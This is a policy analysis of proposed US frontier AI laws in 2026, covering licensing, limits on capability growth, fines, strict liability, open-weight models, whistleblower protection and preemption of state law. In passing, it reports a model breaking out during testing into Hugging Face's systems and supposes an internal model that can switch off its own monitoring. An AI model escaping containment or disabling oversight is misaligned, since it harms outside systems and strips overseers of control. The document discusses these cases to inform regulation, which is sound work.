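Licensing was a mainstream proposal in 2023. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licenses for powerful frontier models that year. A framework published the same year by Sen. Blumenthal's office would have required companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. A license would have depended largely on how the company was run, because keeping one would have required programs for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.

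Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require government approval for each model. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill relies on private, independent verification organizations to do the testing.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would impose more than a reporting duty but less than a license. A company would have to take part in the Energy Department's evaluation program before deploying an advanced system, and give the department any materials it requested, which could include code, training data and weights. But the model would not have to pass the evaluation. A company that cooperated fully could deploy a model with alarming results, and the department would then have to persuade Congress to act. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

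SAFE is closer to a license. Its evaluators would test models against safety standards that the government sets, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In practice, its difference from MONITOR may depend on whether a company must wait for the test results before releasing a model. If so, SAFE works much like MONITOR, but if the company only has to submit the model for testing, a late evaluation would not hold up the release.

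OpenAI's federal proposal from June, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, illustrates the first of those choices. It notes that frontier developers already work with CAISI on evaluations before deployment, so a mandatory program would build on existing work. But Khan's analysis of the proposal, published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), points out that the evaluator could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

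### Limits on capability growth

SAFE's powers to limit capability growth or its inputs, and to require human oversight of AI research, are meant to control how quickly the next model arrives, which licensing each model does not do.

The case for such limits is that people need time to test one generation of models, and to repair the systems those models can attack, before the next generation appears. That time could shrink quickly if AI systems take over most AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office cites *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, which suggests that the tools do not yet exist.

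A limit on inputs is easier to check but may not slow progress much. Suppose CAISI let a company double its training compute every year. If better methods also made each operation six times as productive, the company would progress as much as if it had used twelve times the compute with the old methods. To slow progress, CAISI would also have to limit other inputs, such as the compute used for experiments.

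A limit on capabilities restricts the right thing but requires a reliable measure. The uncertainty range around one leading model's score on Epoch AI's capability index is about seven points wide. Under a limit of ten points a year, CAISI would struggle to tell from one quarter's results whether a company was keeping within it.

Human oversight also needs a definition. If an AI system proposes 2,000 experiments a day and one researcher approves them all in an eight-hour shift, each gets about 14 seconds of attention, yet the company could truthfully report that a human had approved every one.

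Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after enactment, which would be September 2028 if the bill became law in March 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February, it would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, which makes the delay less dangerous. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office described that power as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The government could not use it to slow a company whose models were improving quickly unless there was an emergency.

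Combining SAFE with the tracking program in the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let officials collect a year of data before setting any limit. The Sanders bill would instead ban superintelligence permanently, Barrett reported. That avoids having to choose a growth rate, but it requires a test for when a model counts as superintelligent.

### What the administration already does

The executive branch has been influencing releases without any of these statutes. Roll Call reported that President Trump's June executive order set up voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

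The practice since then has looked less voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs the order on voluntary reviews |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access |
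| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes its framework for reviews and declines to publish it |

OpenAI agreed to the limited launch, so this was not a legal prohibition. The think tank infers that OpenAI had learned from what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing makes that plausible, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called the change of plan "bad news." Either way, a company preparing a release now has to consider what officials might do if it refuses a request.

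The White House SI Force has set a December 31 deadline for companies to hire outside safety auditors, though no federal statute requires such audits. It is unclear how the government would respond if a company missed the deadline, but it might rebuke the company publicly or use export controls again.

This practice changes the debate about licensing, because companies would not be free to release whatever they like even if Congress passed no licensing law. Congress could write approval into statute, replace it with a narrower power, or leave the present arrangement in place, with rules that companies and the public cannot read.

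### The case for approval

The argument for requiring approval before release rests on the claim that some harm cannot be undone. This is clearly true of open-weight models, because nobody can recall every copy. It is less true of a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. But a few days of access could be enough for someone to obtain a weapon design, and they would still have it after the developer switched the model off.

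The next claim is that penalties come too late. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most $500 million. Even if courts worked perfectly, liability would give the company reason to take only a tenth of the precautions the risk warrants. A rule that applies before release does not depend on what the company can pay afterwards.

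The third claim is that competition pushes developers to release models too soon. A company that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to one that does not. If every developer must wait for approval, each is less likely to lose customers by waiting. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories, some of whom run these companies, evidently wanted help with a problem they could not solve alone. In September, Schiff drew a similar lesson from social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting technology companies regulate themselves.

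These claims justify some check before release, but they justify government approval only if evaluators can also tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Evaluators can often do this for hacking, but there is no accepted test for loss of control, so an official asked to approve a model would have to rely heavily on judgment. Approval also comes too late for break-outs during testing, which happen before anyone applies to release the model, so an emergency power over internal use would still be necessary.

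### Delay, mistakes and competitors

GPT-5.6 waited 12 days between its limited launch and the reported green light. For a company that replaces its best model every two months, that is a fifth of the model's time as the newest product. The delay is a real drawback, but a modest one if the review prevents a serious misuse. An understaffed licensing office could take much longer. When Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees in 1992 and hire more reviewers, the time to approve a new drug roughly halved over the decade. A similar fee would work for AI developers, which can easily afford it.

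Evaluators would also make mistakes. Suppose developers submit 40 models in a year, two of which are dangerous, and the evaluation catches 90 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. It would flag about two dangerous models and four safe ones, so roughly two-thirds of the flagged models would be safe. Blocking all of them would be hard to defend. Examining them more closely would be much more reasonable, and could clear most of the safe ones within weeks.

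Licensing can protect companies that already have a license. OpenAI was the market leader when it advocated licensing in 2023, and in September Schiff said he was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation." Their support doesn't make licensing a bad idea, but it is a reason to examine who would bear the burden. A large company can sell its existing model while a new one awaits approval, whereas a start-up may have nothing else to sell. Congress could reduce this disadvantage by having a company's first model reviewed ahead of others in the queue. Exempting small companies would be riskier, for the same reason that a size test fits badly with licensing.

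Licensing is harder to apply to foreign developers. An American license could cover a Chinese company that sells access in the United States, but not one that publishes its weights abroad. American companies would then have to wait for permission while foreign ones did not. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, replies that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," meaning that people trust a technology more when someone can control it.

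That may help American companies sell to banks and hospitals, but it does nothing about a foreign model that can write a cyberattack. The problem grows the longer approval takes. A 12-day review would use a small part of the seven-month lead that closed models had over open ones on an older cyber test, and a six-month queue would use nearly all of it.

### Political misuse and the Pentagon dispute

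An official who can refuse a company permission can influence it without refusing, by leaving its application unanswered or approving a rival's model first. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, favor a developer in which the president's family has invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, unlike the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

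That dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

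The Pentagon was choosing a supplier, not deciding whether the public could use a model, and a military customer has a legitimate interest in whether a vendor can change its software. The appeals court's decision also makes it harder to call the whole episode abuse. But one court did find retaliation against the company, and the Commerce Department also restricted the company's models that year. This is good evidence that a developer in a political fight with an administration could reasonably fear asking that administration for a license.

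The government's action against Anthropic is weaker evidence against legislating, because it relied on laws that Congress had not written for AI releases. Declining to pass a licensing law would leave those powers in place. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a deadline for each decision. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, provided that it comes with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

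The July bill's exclusivity rule might have blocked the June export controls, if a court found that they were based substantially on a fear of imminent catastrophe. It would not have blocked the Pentagon's designation, which was based on Anthropic's control over its own models. Congress would need to separately limit the use of procurement powers to punish a company for its views.

Court review also has to be quick to be useful. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic started in February, and the California ruling came in August. Developers can release several models in that time. In a licensing law, Congress could let a company go to court as soon as the government refused approval or missed its deadline, and require a ruling within two or three weeks. It could also give the licensing decision to an independent body, as the 2023 framework proposed, although the Supreme Court has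 been giving presidents more power to remove the heads of such bodies.

Officials could still informally ask a company to hold back a model, as they did with GPT-5.6. But a legal deadline and the option of going to a judge would make it easier for the company to decline.

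## Penalties, liability, whistleblowers and state law

A developer that breaks a federal AI law could owe fines to the government, damages to the people it harmed, or both. The July FRONTIER Act would rely on fines and one criminal offense. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable to third parties harmed by their models.

### Fines and prison

Under the House text, the size of the fine depends on which duty the developer violates. The table shows each fine for a 30-day violation by a developer that has just entered the very large tier, with a little over $5 billion in revenue over 36 months, or about $1.67 billion a year.

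| Violation | Fine | Cost of 30 days | Share of a year's revenue | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with a frontier model while unregistered | $10,000 a day | $300,000 | 0.02 percent | US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Breaking the rules on frameworks, reports, audits or IVOs | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $30 million | 1.8 percent | The same |
| Defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day | Up to $300 million | 18 percent | US Attorney General only |

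A $30 million fine would be unpleasant for this company, but the leading developers are much bigger. At Anthropic's rate of spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, $30 million would cover less than seven hours. The total rises with several violations, so a company that deployed three models without their public reports could owe $90 million for the same 30 days.

The European Union instead ties its maximum penalty to revenue. A developer of a general-purpose model can owe up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or 15 million euros if that is more. For the company in the table, 3 percent is $50 million. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, it is $1.2 billion. A single violation of the July bill's ordinary duties would have to continue for more than three years to reach that amount.

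The fine for defying an emergency order has a similar weakness. The developer of a model that brings in more than $3.65 billion a year, or over $10 million a day, would take in more by ignoring the order than it would owe in fines. Other parts of the section discourage this. A court must order compliance once the government shows a violation, and anyone who willfully breaks an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. That would put an executive who told engineers to keep the model running at personal risk.

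The bill has no criminal penalty for violating its other duties. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, and that would cover a false incident report to the Commerce Department. It would less clearly cover a false safety report on a company's own website.

A state attorney general who sues first must pause the case if the US Attorney General sues over the same violations. The state's case resumes only if the federal one ends without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient, court-approved federal settlement might end the state's case too. GAAIA had the same feature, which the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described as a federal power to "freeze and override" state lawsuits.

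GAAIA's fines ran up to $1 million a day. State laws cap theirs at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP, so a violation lasting more than three days could bring a larger fine under GAAIA than under any of them. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office said SAFE would impose civil penalties but gave no amount. Some senators from both parties want both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

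### Suing a developer

Fines go to the government, and the July bill gives victims no new right to sue a developer. A company that a model had hacked would have to rely on state tort law, usually by claiming negligence. It would need to prove that:

- the developer owed it a duty of care
- the developer was careless
- the carelessness caused the harm
- the law compensates that type of loss.

It could be hard to prove that OpenAI was careless in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI holds the records of how it set up the test and the industry has no settled standard for containing a model. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. A jury might call that careless, but the delay would account only for harm that a quicker response could have prevented. A negligence claim could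 also be difficult because many states restrict such claims for purely financial harm, and the data known to have leaked by late July was mostly answers to a hacking benchmark.

As Hashim and colleagues describe it, SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the bill does not also require proof of carelessness, this would be strict liability. Hugging Face would need to prove only that OpenAI's model entered its systems, that the entry was unintended, and that it caused a loss. OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

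The rule's scope depends on what "unintended" means. If it means unintended by the developer, the rule covers a criminal's use of a model to rob a bank, but if it means unintended by anyone, the rule covers only cases where a model acts on its own. "Third parties" presumably excludes customers, so a firm whose own AI agent deleted its database would have to sue under its contract.

Strict liability affects which tests a developer runs, as well as the outcome of lawsuits. Suppose a developer's cyber tests have a 2 percent chance each year of letting a model escape and cause outsiders $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, and a $4 million containment system would halve it. Under negligence law, a careful developer buys the system because it costs less than the $5 million of expected harm it prevents, and then owes nothing if a model escapes anyway. Outsiders bear the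 remaining $5 million. Under strict liability, the developer bears that $5 million, so it also has a reason to drop tests that are worth less than that.

Courts already apply strict liability to blasting with explosives and a few other abnormally dangerous activities. Porcaro wants them to treat advanced AI the same way, because some of its risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever the developer does. Under the modern test, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. This year's break-outs harmed computer systems rather than people, and using AI models is now very common, though training and testing frontier models is not. A court could easily rule either way, which is an argument for Congress to decide.

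Several other texts would do so:

- The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a strict-liability bill that allows class actions, bars forced arbitration and gives victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. Negligence and product liability claims would remain available.
- Under Rep. Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act, outsiders would face fewer obstacles in suing the companies that develop AI, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
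- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care in their September draft, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

A duty of care usually makes developers liable only if they were careless, so it would help victims less than strict liability would. But it would remove any doubt that developers owe the duty.

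The July bill's one liability rule protects auditors. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that the IVO caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost $2 billion in such a catastrophe could not sue an IVO that had carelessly approved the model. Without some protection, few firms would enter a market in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But developers choose and pay the IVOs, and immunity removes one of the IVOs' reasons to be thorough. A cap on damages would have kept some of that incentive.

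### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the copies. If it stayed liable for versions that others modify, and needed approval before publishing, it might never publish weights.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. He adds that it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer that pays for its customers' accidents would rather run the service itself. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a similar case against California's SB 1047 in 2024, objecting to the bill's shutdown requirement and to holding original developers responsible for later misuse.

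SAFE's sponsors did not mention open-weight models in their November announcement, though one of them, Rep. Don Beyer, said they were still seeking input on the text. Sen. Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, amended his bill in response to critics. The amendments limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer still controlled and made anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning a model the responsible developer of the new version.

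A developer's potential liability depends on how many copies of its model are in use. Suppose people run 100,000 modified versions of a model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing $100 million in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A company with billions in revenue could pay that, so liability would not end open-weight release entirely. But a university or start-up could not, and it earns nothing from most of the copies. Requiring approval before publication would delay release but create no continuing liability, so it would be the lighter burden if the regulator works quickly.

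Wiener's solution works best for expensive modifications. Removing a model's safety training takes very little compute, so a threshold based on fine-tuning costs would leave the original developer liable when someone does this. That result is defensible because the developer can anticipate the removal. Before publishing the model, it can have testers remove the safeguards and measure what the model does without them. Congress could make the developer liable for dangers that such a test would have revealed, and make whoever modified the model liable for the rest.

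### Whistleblowers

The coalition letter ARI published in September cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" and the summer's incidents as reasons for Congress to act. If a company hides an incident, an employee may be the only source.

GAAIA would have protected employees from retaliation only if they reported a violation of federal law. Bullock considers this a serious defect, partly because state law already protects such reports in California, where most of the relevant employees live, and partly because dangerous work may be legal.

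Suppose an engineer discovers that a model her company uses internally can switch off its own monitoring, but the company has broken no law. If she warned the Commerce Department and the company fired her, GAAIA would not protect her. Sen. Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Bullock calls the gold standard, would protect her if the danger to public health, public safety or national security was "substantial and specific."

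The July FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. An engineer could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, but if only five people knew about the problem, her employer could probably guess who reported it. The sponsors may have left out whistleblower protection because they kept only GAAIA's Commerce Department provisions, and the Labor Department handles most federal retaliation complaints.

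California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The July bill would probably not preempt that protection, because it preempts rules on disclosures "by a developer", not by an employee. Staff in other states would have to depend on their own state's laws.

According to Bullock, Trahan's office had signaled that it might broaden GAAIA's whistleblower protection. Neither the SAFE announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three newest bills mentions whistleblowers. Congress could also pass Grassley's bill separately. SAFE would require resident government evaluators, who might notice some of what an employee would otherwise have to report, but they would see less of a company's private arguments than employees do.

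### Three versions of preemption

GAAIA would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." This restriction was much more limited than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that, according to FPF, the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1.

The phrase is still broad. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not only at what it claims to regulate. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that California could not get around a federal law on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of the meat. On that approach, a child-safety law for companies that run chatbots could be preempted if the companies could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thinks GAAIA would almost certainly have displaced Texas's AI law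 and Colorado's SB 189 too, although neither is mainly about catastrophic risk.

The July bill is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle it, and incident reporting. States could still set safety standards. A state could order developers to secure their models' weights, for example, but could not require an outside inspection to check that they had.

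The July version is harsher on the states in two ways. Its bar on state laws has no end date, whereas GAAIA's expired after three years. The bar would also take effect immediately, before the federal duties begin. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California, New York and Illinois would have to stop enforcing their overlapping rules that day, and the first federal frameworks would be due a year later. The states could argue that their existing duties are not "new," but the same sentence of the bill bars them from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

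Trahan's November revision would set a federal minimum and let states go further. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three newest bills overrides stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling," and its Republican sponsor, Rep. Celeste Maloy, said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates criticized it, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

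### Dangerous models below the federal threshold

Preemption matters most for models that a federal bill does not cover. A California start-up might train a model with 3 x 10^25 operations that turns out to be very good at breaking into hospital networks.

| Version | Federal duties on the start-up | What California could require |
|---|---|---|
| GAAIA (June) | None | No rules specifically for developing the model, for three years |
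| FRONTIER Act (July) | None | Safety standards, and arguably a safety plan and audits, but probably not incident reports |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | None, if the threshold stays at 10^26 | All of these |

In all three cases, California could still apply general laws such as those on fraud and negligence.

GAAIA left the clearest gap because its duties applied to only a few developers, while its preemption covered "any" model. Nobody could have required the start-up to test the model before releasing it.

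The July bill is harder to interpret. Its preemption protects AI developers of every size, whether or not they have a frontier model. But the preempted areas of disclosure and audits both depend on the term "catastrophic risk," which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model. California could argue that it may regulate the start-up's model because that model cannot pose a catastrophic risk as defined. The start-up would reply that Congress wrote "AI model" rather than "frontier model" to keep states from regulating smaller developers too.

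California's argument is weaker for incident reports, because that area covers safety and security incidents "involving an AI model" without mentioning catastrophic risk. The area's heading refers to frontier AI, which might help the state a little. If the argument failed and someone stole the hacking model's weights, the start-up would not have to tell any regulator.

The Under Secretary could widen this gap by raising the federal threshold. If it rose to 10^27, models between 10^26 and 10^27 would lose their federal duties. States could then require safety plans and audits for those models on California's reading, but on the start-up's reading they could not. Congress could prevent the dispute by limiting preemption to developers that have federal duties on the same subject.

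A federal minimum avoids the legal gap, though a state still has to act. Only three states have passed frontier AI laws so far, but a large state can apply its law to companies based elsewhere when they sell to its residents. It would have more trouble applying that law to a model that a developer in another state, such as Nevada, used only in-house.

### One national standard or many

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. According to Ripon Advance, the House sponsors' summary describes uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists greater uniformity among the reasons GAAIA's sponsors gave in a joint op-ed. A model released in California is available in Ohio the same day, and a cyberattack can cross state borders. If every developer follows California's rules to keep its California customers,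 people in Ohio live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out.

Differences between state laws are a small problem at present. Bullock describes the transparency provisions in the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical, and a company can meet different reporting deadlines by following the shortest. The problem would grow if 20 states adopted different tests, or if one state required a company to publish details that another wanted kept secret.

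Bullock's better argument for federal rules is that the federal government is more able to regulate. The Commerce Department has decades of experience with complicated regulation, and he thinks Illinois, even at its best, has a small fraction of the federal government's capacity. This supports having a federal regulator, but it does not require stopping states from regulating too. Bullock thinks it would be very reasonable to displace state laws on catastrophic risk in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects, but he objects to displacing much more state law than that.

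States have moved faster than Congress, and Bullock worries that broad preemption would block stronger laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders asked for a strong federal floor and warned against trading strong state laws for "weaker federal standards." State officials would also be a backup if a Commerce Secretary had no interest in enforcing the federal law.

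A federal minimum adds to companies' duties without relieving them of any state ones. Obernolte joined the negotiations because he wanted preemption and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it. A bill without preemption may be better policy but have a harder time winning Republican votes.

### Preemption without the federal duties

A company could accept the protection from state law and then sue to overturn the federal duties, perhaps by arguing that having to publish a safety plan violates its freedom of speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle content such as hate speech and disinformation. A challenge to a safety plan requirement would be weaker because safety plans are less politically charged, but it would not be frivolous.

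When a court strikes down part of a statute, it normally keeps whatever can work without that part, unless Congress clearly would not have wanted the remainder alone. The July bill does not specify which parts should be struck down together. A court could therefore strike down the duty to publish frameworks but leave the preemption section in place, and then neither Congress's rule nor California's would apply.

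States could cite *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) against preemption. In that case, the Supreme Court held that federal preemption must rest on a law that regulates private parties and cannot just be an order to the states. But the Court also accepted the law that deregulated airlines, because it gave airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules, and AI developers would claim a similar right.

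Congress could settle this in advance by tying each part of the preemption to the matching federal duty. States would lose their power over safety plans only when the federal duty to publish them took effect, and would regain it if a court blocked that duty. This would also close the one-year gap after enactment and keep state audit laws in force if the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO.
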